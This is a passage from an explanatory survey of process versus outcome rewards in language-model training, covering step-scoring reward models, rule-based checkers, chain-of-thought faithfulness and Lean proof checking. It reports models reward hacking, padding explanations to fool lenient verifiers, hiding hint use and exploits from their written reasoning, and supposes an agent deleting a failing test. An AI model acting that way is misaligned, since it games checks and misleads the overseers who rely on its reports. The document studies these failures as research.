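The case for TIPS therefore rests on the experiments, one of which shows the inequality's gap in practice. When Fan and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suspect it had learned to detect wrong solutions without locating the errors. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving on both measures. Writing out its thoughts first also helped the Qwen3 checker, which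 gained 13.9 points on ProcessBench, compared with 0.7 for a variant that gave only labels.

Better error-finding didn't help much with choosing answers. When checkers picked one of eight solutions, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached 72.8% and the TIPS version 73.3%, although their ProcessBench scores were 25 points apart. A perfect picker would have reached 78.1%. Gains were also smaller on agent tasks, such as searching for information or calling tools, where the same checker's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it left something out or gave up too early, so there may be no bad step to find.

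### Step scores as a training reward

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and reported that the attempt was unsuccessful for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since labels from models were not good enough and labels from people did not scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

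Later experiments support the worry about reward hacking. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using the product of a PRM's step scores as the reward, instead of a check on the answer. The PRM's scores rose quickly, but the share of right answers hardly changed. The model learned to write wordy, neatly numbered steps that each looked plausible but led to wrong answers.

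Their own method uses the PRM only as a fallback. If some attempts at a problem pass the answer check and others fail, it uses ordinary GRPO. If every attempt fails, GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures, so the method uses the PRM's step scores instead. Small models often fail every attempt. Before training, the 1.5B model did so on 45.6% of problems in MATH and on 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH set.

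When the fallback applies, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same attempt. An attempt with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 gives its steps credits of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The method then subtracts the average credit over all steps of all attempts at the problem and divides by the standard deviation. If a model found a phrase that raised every credit by the same amount, it would gain nothing, because the average would rise too. However, when scores are positive, early steps collect more credit than late ones because more steps follow them. If the only other attempt had two steps at 0.9 each, its credits would be 1.8 and 0.9, and the average over all five steps would be 1.16. Its second step would then count as below average, while the first step of the worse attempt would count as above average, even though both steps scored 0.9.

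The results below are for the 1.5B model, averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0% |
| VeriGate's step credits on every problem | 21.7% |
| Answer check (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Answer check (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Answer check, with product of PRM scores as fallback | 26.7% |
| Answer check, with step credits as fallback (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

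Using step scores alone worked worse than ignoring them. Most of the improvement came from giving the answer check priority whenever it applied, and the more refined step credits added about a point. Agrawal and colleagues report an overall gain of about 20%, which is the average of the relative gains on the six tests. Accuracy was 3 percentage points higher than with GRPO and about 1 point higher than with Dr. GRPO, and most of the gain over GRPO came from a single test. With a 7B model, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points.

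They also report better reasoning. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on the PRM's product averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from a second one, Math-Shepherd. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The gap between the first model's scores is a clear sign of reward hacking. The VeriGate model's scores are weaker evidence of good reasoning, since both models got fewer than 2% of these problems right, and a checker trained on Math-Shepherd labels is the worst in the ProcessBench table. VeriGate also treats unsound solutions with right answers the same way GRPO does, because it applies the PRM only to groups in which every attempt failed.

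All the mathematical methods assume that it's possible to return to any step and continue from it repeatedly. For example, a program can copy the first four lines of a solution and continue them eight different ways. Sampling continuations from every step is impractical on real hardware, because a robot that has knocked over a glass can't go back to the moment before unless somebody sets the scene up again, and even then it won't be quite the same.

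Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, get step rewards from past attempts instead. They train a classifier to tell moments in successful attempts from moments in failed ones. For an action a in a situation s, the reward is

r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip( log [w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)] )

where r_out is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, w⁺ and w⁻ are how often the pair occurs at that point in successful and failed attempts, λ sets the weight of the second term, and the clipping keeps that term within fixed limits. A pair that occurs in 6% of successes and 2% of failures gets log 3, or about 1.1, before weighting. In their experiments this made fine-tuning of π₀, a general robot-control model, about twice as fast, and robots learned some tasks that they had failed to learn from outcomes alone.

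Tsao and colleagues prove that, if actions have fully predictable effects, any behaviour that maximises the new reward also maximises the success rate. The reward again measures usefulness, but that matters less for a robot lifting a cup than for a proof, because the owner mostly wants the cup lifted and can include any requirements for how the arm moves in the definition of success. The same approach suits many software agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the outcome.

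### What outcomes can teach in principle

If outcome feedback does worse in an experiment, it may carry too little information, or the training algorithm may fail to make good use of the information it carries. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie separate these two possible causes in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

People who expect outcome feedback to need much more data usually reason that good whole solutions are much rarer than good steps. Suppose a dataset contains the right choice half the time at each of ten steps. A learner trained on step scores has plenty of good examples of each step, but only one solution in 1,024 gets all ten right. With twenty steps, it is about one in a million. If a learner needed complete good solutions, the amount of data required would grow exponentially with the length of the task.

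Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the length of the task, provided the data cover, step by step, the situations and choices that a good policy would meet. Roughly speaking, the learner can look for step rewards whose totals match the observed outcomes, and a lemma in the proof limits the error in those totals for a policy that combines the same steps differently.

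A polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the length, a 100-step task could need 10,000 times as much data. The theorem also covers only the amount of data, not computation, so finding step rewards that fit the totals might take impossibly long. And it assumes good coverage, but in practice a model has to find good steps by itself. The 1.5B model had no successful solution to learn from on problems where all its attempts failed.

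The theorem also does not cover soundness as a goal in itself, because it defines the outcome as the sum of the step rewards, not as whether the final answer matches an answer key. No amount of answer-key data will teach a learner to reject the crossed-out sixes.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that a policy's *advantage function*, the change in the expected result that a step brings about, can serve as an optimal process reward. If a false step lowers a solution's chance of success from 60% to 37.5%, its advantage is −0.225. This is more informative than Math-Shepherd's score of 0.375, which doesn't show whether the step helped or hurt. But the reward is optimal only for reaching good outcomes, so an invalid step such as crossing out the sixes gets +0.10 if it raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 100%.

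### The safety argument and its price

Some people want process supervision even where it doesn't improve accuracy. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that systems trained on an outcome measure may learn to game it, and that this becomes more dangerous as the systems become more capable. They preferred systems that work through steps people can understand and endorse. Such systems can also help with long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where the outcome comes too late to train on.

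Uesato and colleagues give a more detailed version of the argument, using the example of an assistant trained on its users' total reported satisfaction. The assistant could raise its reward by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action when it happens, and later satisfaction doesn't change the rating, the assistant may still influence what its users want, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. A developer could instead keep the outcome measure and penalise manipulation when somebody spots it, but training could still reward undetected manipulation.

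The argument holds if the person or model scoring a step judges the action on its merits, but not if the score is the share of continuations that succeed or a classifier's estimate of whether the action looks like past successes. If manipulation raises satisfaction, a manipulative step will lead to success more often and score well. Math-Shepherd, PRIME and the robot rewards all score individual steps, but the incentive still comes from the outcome. The same is true when a human rater approves whatever seems likely to work.

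To score steps, people have to understand them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout. A developer can train a system on measurements of power consumption and chip area without knowing much about layout, but needs an expert to judge the individual decisions. Step-by-step approval also rules out the best layouts if they depend on moves that no expert would approve. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits most others.

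AI safety researchers call a loss of performance in exchange for safety an *alignment tax*. OpenAI claimed in 2023 that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because its PRM picked more correct answers than its ORM, but added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case, as Uesato and colleagues also note, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer, so process and outcome supervision mostly reward the same solutions. The safety argument matters most for tasks where the two disagree, such as keeping a user satisfied. A system that does not manipulate the user will probably get lower ratings on those tasks.

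## Steps checked by fixed rules, and what written reasoning leaves out

A program can score a step if someone has written explicit rules for what makes it right. The program needs no human reader or process reward model (PRM), so confident wording can't raise the score. A proof assistant checks every line of a formal proof this way, but little other work is written in a formal language, so researchers have looked for tasks in which at least part of the reasoning follows fixed rules.

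### A checklist for medical trials

One such task is judging a clinical trial's *risk of bias*, meaning how likely its design was to distort its result. Reviewers do this before they combine the results of several trials. Guidelines from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews, break the judgement into smaller questions. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained a language model to answer these questions and then give a verdict.

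For bias from randomisation there are four questions. Does the trial's report explain how the researchers assigned patients to groups? Was the method random? Could anyone have predicted the next assignment? Did the groups probably differ from the start? The following rules, applied in order, turn the answers into a verdict:

1. If the report doesn't explain the assignment, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method wasn't random, the risk is high.
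3. If the sequence was predictable, the risk is moderate.
4. If the groups probably differed from the start, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise the risk is low.

One example is a 2015 trial of stem-cell transplants for Crohn's disease. A computer generated the allocation sequence, nobody enrolling patients could foresee it, and the groups were comparable, so the risk of bias from randomization was low.

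The reward for a response is

R = Σₜ (aₜqₜ + bₜlₜ) + v

where qₜ scores whether the model takes up the right question at step t, lₜ scores its answer to that question, v scores the final verdict, and aₜ and bₜ are fixed weights. Suppose a report doesn't explain the assignment, so that the first rule makes the risk moderate. A model that wrongly describes the method as random but predictable also arrives at "moderate", through the third rule. A check of the verdict alone would give it full reward, whereas the step check withholds credit for the false answers.

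Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with the full reward. F1 here is an average over the risk levels, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

| Test set | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, steps and verdict | F1, verdict only | F1, steps and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 81.5 | 87.9 | 70.2 | 76.7 |
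| RoBBR Cochrane | 63.1 | 65.2 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| RoBBR Non-Cochrane | 56.8 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 47.2 |

The 6.5-point F1 gain reported in the abstract is for CochraneForest. The gains on the other two datasets were 0.5 and 2.1 points.

Rewarding the steps but not the verdict raised accuracy on CochraneForest to just 40.2%, from 32.9% before any training. This is surprising, because a model that answers every question correctly only has to apply the rules to get the verdict right. Learned judges did not help either. When Pronesti and colleagues rewarded the verdict and also had a general language model score the steps, accuracy was 78.2%. With a medical PRM scoring them, it was 76.8%. Both figures are below the 81.5% from rewarding the verdict alone, although the paper's text calls this an improvement over outcome-only training.

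The fixed rules also cover only part of the task. They turn answers into a verdict, but they can't establish whether a trial's report explains its randomisation, which requires reading the report. Pronesti and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, write the answer key for the steps after telling it the correct verdict. Two master's students in language processing then checked 20 examples and found 96.7% of the labels correct. The program compares answers with this key without error, but any errors in the key carry over into its results, and a model given the verdict may pick answers that lead to it. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), a test for the same medical task, addresses part of this problem by using an older Cochrane checklist that requires evidence for each judgement, so a lucky guess at the risk level doesn't count as a grounded answer.

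### Checking claims about chess positions

The medical checklist already existed, but Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to create a comparable structure for chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They first trained models on 10,000 examples of chess analysis in a fixed format. Each example considers several candidate moves, states whether each one captures a piece or gives check, how play would probably continue, who would be ahead, and the chance of winning, and then chooses a move. Because every claim appears in a predictable place, a program can extract it and check it against the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

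During reinforcement learning, the model earns reward for the quality of its move and the accuracy of its claims. A claimed win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's value, and the credit falls linearly to zero at 10 points. A claim of 87% earns about half credit if Stockfish's value is 82%. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of claim the model most often gets wrong. Models soon learned to say whether a move gives check, so the weight of that claim fell from one seventh to 0.05, while the weight for predicting the continuation rose to 0.24.

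The table separates the accuracy of the chosen move from the quality of the analysis behind it.

| Model and training | Best move chosen | Win-rate error (points) | Choice agrees with own analysis | Captures described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% | 39.9% |
| Then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% | 21.5% |
| Then outcome and claim rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% | 61.5% |
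| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% | 46.3% |
| Then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% | 12.0% |
| Then outcome and claim rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% | 52.3% |

Outcome rewards more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis worse on every measure here. Adding the claim rewards barely changed accuracy and made the analysis better than before reinforcement learning.

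Some of the decline under outcome rewards probably comes from missing claims as well as false ones, because Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. A model that always claimed 50% could not be off by more than 50 points, so an average error of 73 suggests that the Llama model had stopped giving many estimates. Omitting an estimate is a different failure from inventing one, though it still matters to a reader who wants to follow the analysis.

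The pattern was similar on grade-school mathematics with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Adding claim rewards to outcome rewards left accuracy almost unchanged (76.0% without them, 76.3% with them). But it raised the share of written calculations that were correct from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the conclusion of the reasoning from 62.1% to 88.9%.

None of these measures tests whether a whole solution is sound. The arithmetic check would reject the false step 3 × 4 = 14, but it would miss "there are 2 days in a day", which contains no calculation. It would also accept 16/64 = 1/4 even if the solver used an invalid method, because the equation is true. The chess version takes its reference values from an engine that could have supplied the best move itself, and few unsolved problems come with a source of correct values for every intermediate claim.

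### When a rule accepts too much

A checker can correctly apply the wrong rule. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with access policies, programs that allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved, the user's role and the destination. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and determine exactly which features were enough to settle any decision. The model had to explain a decision by citing the features responsible.

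The exact reward is mainly the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation cites. If three features settle a decision, an explanation that cites only those features scores 1. An explanation that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55. A *sufficiency* verifier, which checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, gives both explanations the maximum score.

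Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against flawed versions of it, and scored every result with the exact reward. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where two scores appear below, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
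| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | May misread which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors, 5% | Misreads 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 |
| Random errors, 15% | Misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
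| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Random errors, 30% | Misreads 30% of features | 0.641 |

The model exploited the two verifiers that ignore irrelevant citations by citing more features. In one sufficiency run, the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the verifier's score on test cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, so training would have seemed to be going well to anyone who saw only the verifier's score.

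The random errors lowered scores on average, but they didn't lead the model to pad its explanations. At the 15% and 30% error rates, the model scored lower after training than before it. This conflicts with Arunkumar and colleagues' conclusion that verifiers that err towards rejection only dilute learning.

A wrong score does little harm if it leaves the order of the attempts intact, because this kind of training only compares attempts within a group. The outdated policy scored explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low, yet the model did about as well as with the exact reward. The outcome-only verifier usually gave all the attempts in a group the same score, because nearly every attempt stated the right decision. As a result, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

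Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing a verifier before training by measuring how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50.4% for the outcome-only verifier, no better than chance, and 20.8% for the sufficiency verifier. In their main experiment, verifiers that gave scores that were too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that gave scores that were too low, when the same amount of misranking reached the model.

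The size of these effects is uncertain. With other software, models and settings, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. The asymmetry between the two kinds of error reappeared with a ratio of 3.2, but the uncertainty interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. They list further limits:

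- The policies are simple rule lists over fixed categories.
- They trained no model above 4 billion parameters.
- In the main experiment, several of the verifiers had only one run.
- A program identified the cited features, and they checked it with a language model instead of people.
- Training on real public policies was too easy to measure any damage.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

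Arunkumar and colleagues could compute why a policy blocked a request, but not why the model gave the explanation it did. A model can cite the right three features even if it reached its answer in some other way. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Turpin and colleagues introduced an influential test of this in 2023. The experimenter adds a cue to a question to push the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes their study and another early one, by Lanham and colleagues, as evidence that explanations often justify an answer after the fact.

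Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions containing hints, some of them deliberately wrong. When Claude used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1. Further reinforcement learning raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, according to The Decoder. When models learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring, they disclosed it less than 2% of the time.

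These figures don't mean that the rest of the reasoning was false or that the model never used it. The models could answer these questions without writing anything down. On a problem too hard to solve that way, a model has to work out part of the answer in writing, so leaving out the decisive consideration may be harder. The test also depends on models following hints. Anthropic has since written in its system cards that the test no longer works because newer models don't use the hints, although other researchers have found that it mostly still works.

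The experiments in which Yu and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short need no hints. Their measure of causal importance is

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the length of the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the eventual answer after k tokens, p_T is its probability after all of them, and JS is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. If the answer has a probability of 90% from the first token to the last, every distance is zero and so is the score. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second half, the score is about 0.27 in bits.

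After training, the score was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. In matrix rearrangement tasks, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. Even a high score would not have guaranteed good reasoning, since an answer can depend heavily on a false step.

Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. Training on a few good worked solutions before reinforcement learning made the model's answers depend more on its reasoning and helped another model recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Adding rewards for those two properties had a similar effect without the worked solutions, and accuracy matched that of ordinary outcome training.

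### Why some developers don't reward the reasoning

OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its graders do not see its models' written reasoning. The usual argument for this practice is that grading the reasoning makes it less useful as evidence, even if it looks better. If a model writes that it is going to special-case a test, a reader learns something that the finished program may not reveal. If a grader lowers the reward whenever such a sentence appears, training can remove the behaviour or only the sentence, and the grader can't tell which has happened.

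In experiments, rewards from learned judges easily changed how models wrote. Kim and colleagues trained one chess model with GPT-4o-mini scoring its reasoning. The model began to write in an informal, thinking-out-loud style, and two other language models rated its reasoning below reasoning trained on fixed checks. Kim and colleagues suspect the judge mistook signs of self-questioning for careful thought. Similarly, Agrawal and colleagues got tidy but wrong steps when they used a PRM.

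This conflicts with the safety argument for process supervision, which is that graders who see only the result will reward whatever produces it, including manipulation. The argument assumes that the system acts on the steps it writes. If it doesn't, approving the steps improves the text but may not change the decision.

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct reward for reasoning that pleases a reader, but training can still change the reasoning. GRPO reinforces every token of a successful attempt, including reasoning that no grader has read, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments the reasoning became less informative even though no one scored it.

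Which consideration matters more depends on what the steps are for. In a risk-of-bias assessment, reviewers need the answers to the individual questions, so somebody has to check them. A developer who reads a model's reasoning to find out whether the model is gaming its tests needs reasoning that hasn't been trained to please graders. A model could serve both purposes by reasoning first and then writing a separate explanation for its user, with graders scoring only the explanation. Somebody would still have to check whether the explanation is true, and even a true explanation could differ from how the model reached its answer.

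Rewards based on fixed rules are a partial exception to the worry about graders. Stockfish's value for a position doesn't depend on how the model phrases its claim, so the reward favours accurate claims over reassuring ones. But checking that the chosen move has the highest claimed win rate can't show whether the model estimated the win rates before choosing the move. A model that picked its move first and then wrote the highest number beside it would also pass.

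### Records of actions

An AI agent that uses software also leaves a record of its actions, such as the commands it ran, the tools it called and the files it changed. If the surrounding system keeps this record, the record's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's own account. A developer can check that the agent ran the tests before it reported success, or that a number in its summary matches the source file, without deciding whether its written reasoning was faithful.

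Training can use such records too. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that scores an agent's intermediate products but not its reasoning. A program uses specified inputs to score each product between 0 and 1, and credits the step that produced it. The reward for the final result goes to the last step. An agent keeps its credit for good intermediate products even if it never submits a valid answer, so two failed attempts can earn different rewards. If the agent produces nothing the program can check, its process reward is zero.

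A record of an agent's actions rarely shows why the agent took them. Suppose an agent deleted a test file. The test may have been obsolete, or it may have been failing because of a bug that the agent didn't fix. Running the deleted test on the old and new versions of the program could show which was true, but not why the agent deleted the file. The agent's written reasoning may state the reason, but the hint experiments show why a developer can't simply trust it.

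## Mathematical proofs: answers, arguments and formal checking

A reader checking a mathematical proof only has to judge whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and doesn't need to know why the author chose it. Mathematics also allows checks that vary widely in strictness. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, a person or a model can grade a written argument, and a proof assistant can check every line of a formal proof.

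### What a right number shows

FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024, applies an answer key to very hard problems. Mathematicians wrote several hundred unpublished problems whose answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check, and aimed to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI was giving its models thousands of research problems instead, because their performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated.

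Even when an answer is hard to guess by luck, a solver can sometimes find it without a proof by extending a pattern from small cases. Suppose you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at the same point. With one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so the number seems to double each time. With six points, there are 31 regions. A solver who assumed doubling would get the right answer for five points but the wrong one for six. A solver could also get 31 by drawing the picture and counting, which gives no argument for seven points.

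A right answer to a well-chosen problem is good evidence that the solver has a method that works on that problem, but much weaker evidence that it has a proof. The answer is enough for someone who only needs the number. Researchers, though, often need to know whether a claim holds in every case, and an answer key for that would contain only "true" or "false", which is easy to guess.

### Grading written proofs

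*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) showed that leading models were much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. The researchers gave the models the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad soon after the contest, and experienced human graders marked the proofs. Models that did well in competitions with numerical answers got less than 5% of the points, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was added later and got about 25%. The models often skipped the justification for a crucial step or generalised from small cases, and they nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. Language models were also poor graders. Two of them marked the same proofs and gave up to 20 times as many points as the human graders.

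These scores were soon out of date. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language. Both scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

People can mark the proofs from one contest, but not the huge number that a model writes in training. DeepSeek's answer, in DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), was to train a grader and a prover together:

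1. Human experts score proofs written by a model. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0.
2. A grader model learns to write a critique of each proof and predict the experts' score. The closer its prediction, the higher its reward.
3. A second grader checks whether the errors named in the critique exist. Without it, the first grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score for an invented reason.
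4. The prover writes a proof, followed by its own critique and score. The trained graders supply its reward.
5. As the prover improves, its mistakes get harder to spot. DeepSeek runs the grader many times on such proofs, keeps the objections that the second grader confirms, and trains the grader on the resulting scores.

In the last rounds, these automatic scores replaced human labels entirely. Apart from a check of the output's format, the prover's reward is

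R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's score for its own proof, and m is the quality of its self-critique, from 0 to 1. Suppose the grader gives a flawed proof 0. If the prover called the proof complete, it earns nothing, but if it described the flaw accurately, it earns 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate self-critique earns 1. The prover therefore does best by finding its own mistakes and repairing them before it submits.

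The incentive reverses when the grader misses a flaw. If s is wrongly 1, a prover that rates its proof as complete can earn the full reward, while one that reports a fatal flaw earns only 0.76. Running the grader many times reduces its random errors but not the errors it makes every time. DeepSeek reported that, when the model could write and revise many proofs, it solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. A learned grader can therefore support a great deal of progress, but anyone who wants to rely on a particular proof still has to read it.

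### What a proof assistant checks

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to check that software would work as intended (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Mathematicians soon began to use it for proofs. The following theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even, and its last three lines are the proof.

```
theorem even_add (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
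    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha]
  rw [hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The statement takes four natural numbers and two assumptions, `ha` (that a is 2m) and `hb` (that b is 2n). It claims that a + b is 2(m + n). Each line of the proof rewrites what remains to be shown:

1. The first line replaces a with 2m, which leaves 2m + b = 2(m + n). The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that `ha` really states a = 2m and that the replacement turns the old goal into the new one.
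2. The second line replaces b with 2n in the same way, which leaves 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. The third line uses a library theorem, k(x + y) = kx + ky, to expand the right-hand side. The kernel checks that this theorem fits the goal when k is 2, x is m and y is n, and that the two sides are now identical.

Without the second line, the last line would leave 2m + b = 2m + 2n unproved, and Lean would report an unfinished proof.

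The user does not have to trust the commands. Each one runs a program called a tactic, which builds a piece of the proof in Lean's basic logical language, and the kernel checks the assembled result. If a faulty tactic builds an invalid piece, the kernel rejects it. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

For a formal proof, checking the process and checking the outcome are the same, because the steps being checked are the product. The search that found those steps needs no check. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving one problem about fluids. Any number of those messages could be nonsense without making the final formal proof less valid.

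Lean also treats the crossed-out sixes differently from an answer key or a human marker. To cross them out, a writer would have to cite a theorem that permits it, and there isn't one, because the rule fails for 13/34. But Lean would accept 16/64 = 1/4 if the writer proved it by ordinary calculation.

### Formal proofs as a training signal

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, using the results of Lean's proof checks. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad. *Nature* published the paper on this result in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

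A language model created AlphaProof's training material by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many variants of each, which produced around 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. At each step, a neural network proposed tactics, Lean applied them and returned what remained to be proved, and a search program decided which partial proof to continue. When Lean accepted a complete proof, training made the network more likely to propose the tactics that had worked.

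AlphaProof loses one point of reward for each tactic it uses, so training favours shorter proofs. The reward has no separate term for whether each step is sound, but an unsound proof cannot pass unless the kernel has a bug. Wen and colleagues' analysis of outcome rewards used β for the chance that an unsound attempt gets rewarded, and here β is zero. A proof with a pointless detour can still pass, but it gets less reward than a direct one. Every attempt at a hard olympiad problem might fail at first, so AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem and trained on those, which took days.

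A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, since a valid proof of a slightly different statement is still useful practice. In the contest, a proof of a mistranslated problem would not have counted, because AlphaProof had to prove the statement that the organisers had set. People translated those problems by hand.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. In other words, there is such a pair beyond any number N. Here is a correct formal version, followed by a faulty one:

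```
∀ N, ∃ p, p > N ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)
∀ N, ∃ p, p > N → Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)
```

The twin prime conjecture can be stated as "for every N there is a p such that p is greater than N, and p and p + 2 are prime". If an arrow meaning "if … then" replaces the first "and", anyone can prove the statement by choosing p = 0. Zero isn't greater than any natural number, and in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. The proof checker Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though the theorem is worthless. One way to catch the mistake is to try to derive something from the statement. The correct version implies that there is a pair of twin primes above 1,000, while the faulty one doesn't imply that any primes exist.

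Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses, though this can still be far less work than reading the proof. The largest case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read in full.

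The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalised it. After Alpöge's release, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, so that nothing in his code could change its meaning. Two independent programs then confirmed that his theorem matched this statement exactly. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof based on this check, dozens of successful compilations and the results of several proof checkers.

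### Added axioms and faulty kernels

A Lean file can also assume what it ought to prove. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file proceed as if the proof were there, while an `axiom` declaration adds a new assumption. For example, a writer could declare the twin prime conjecture as an axiom, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof of it.

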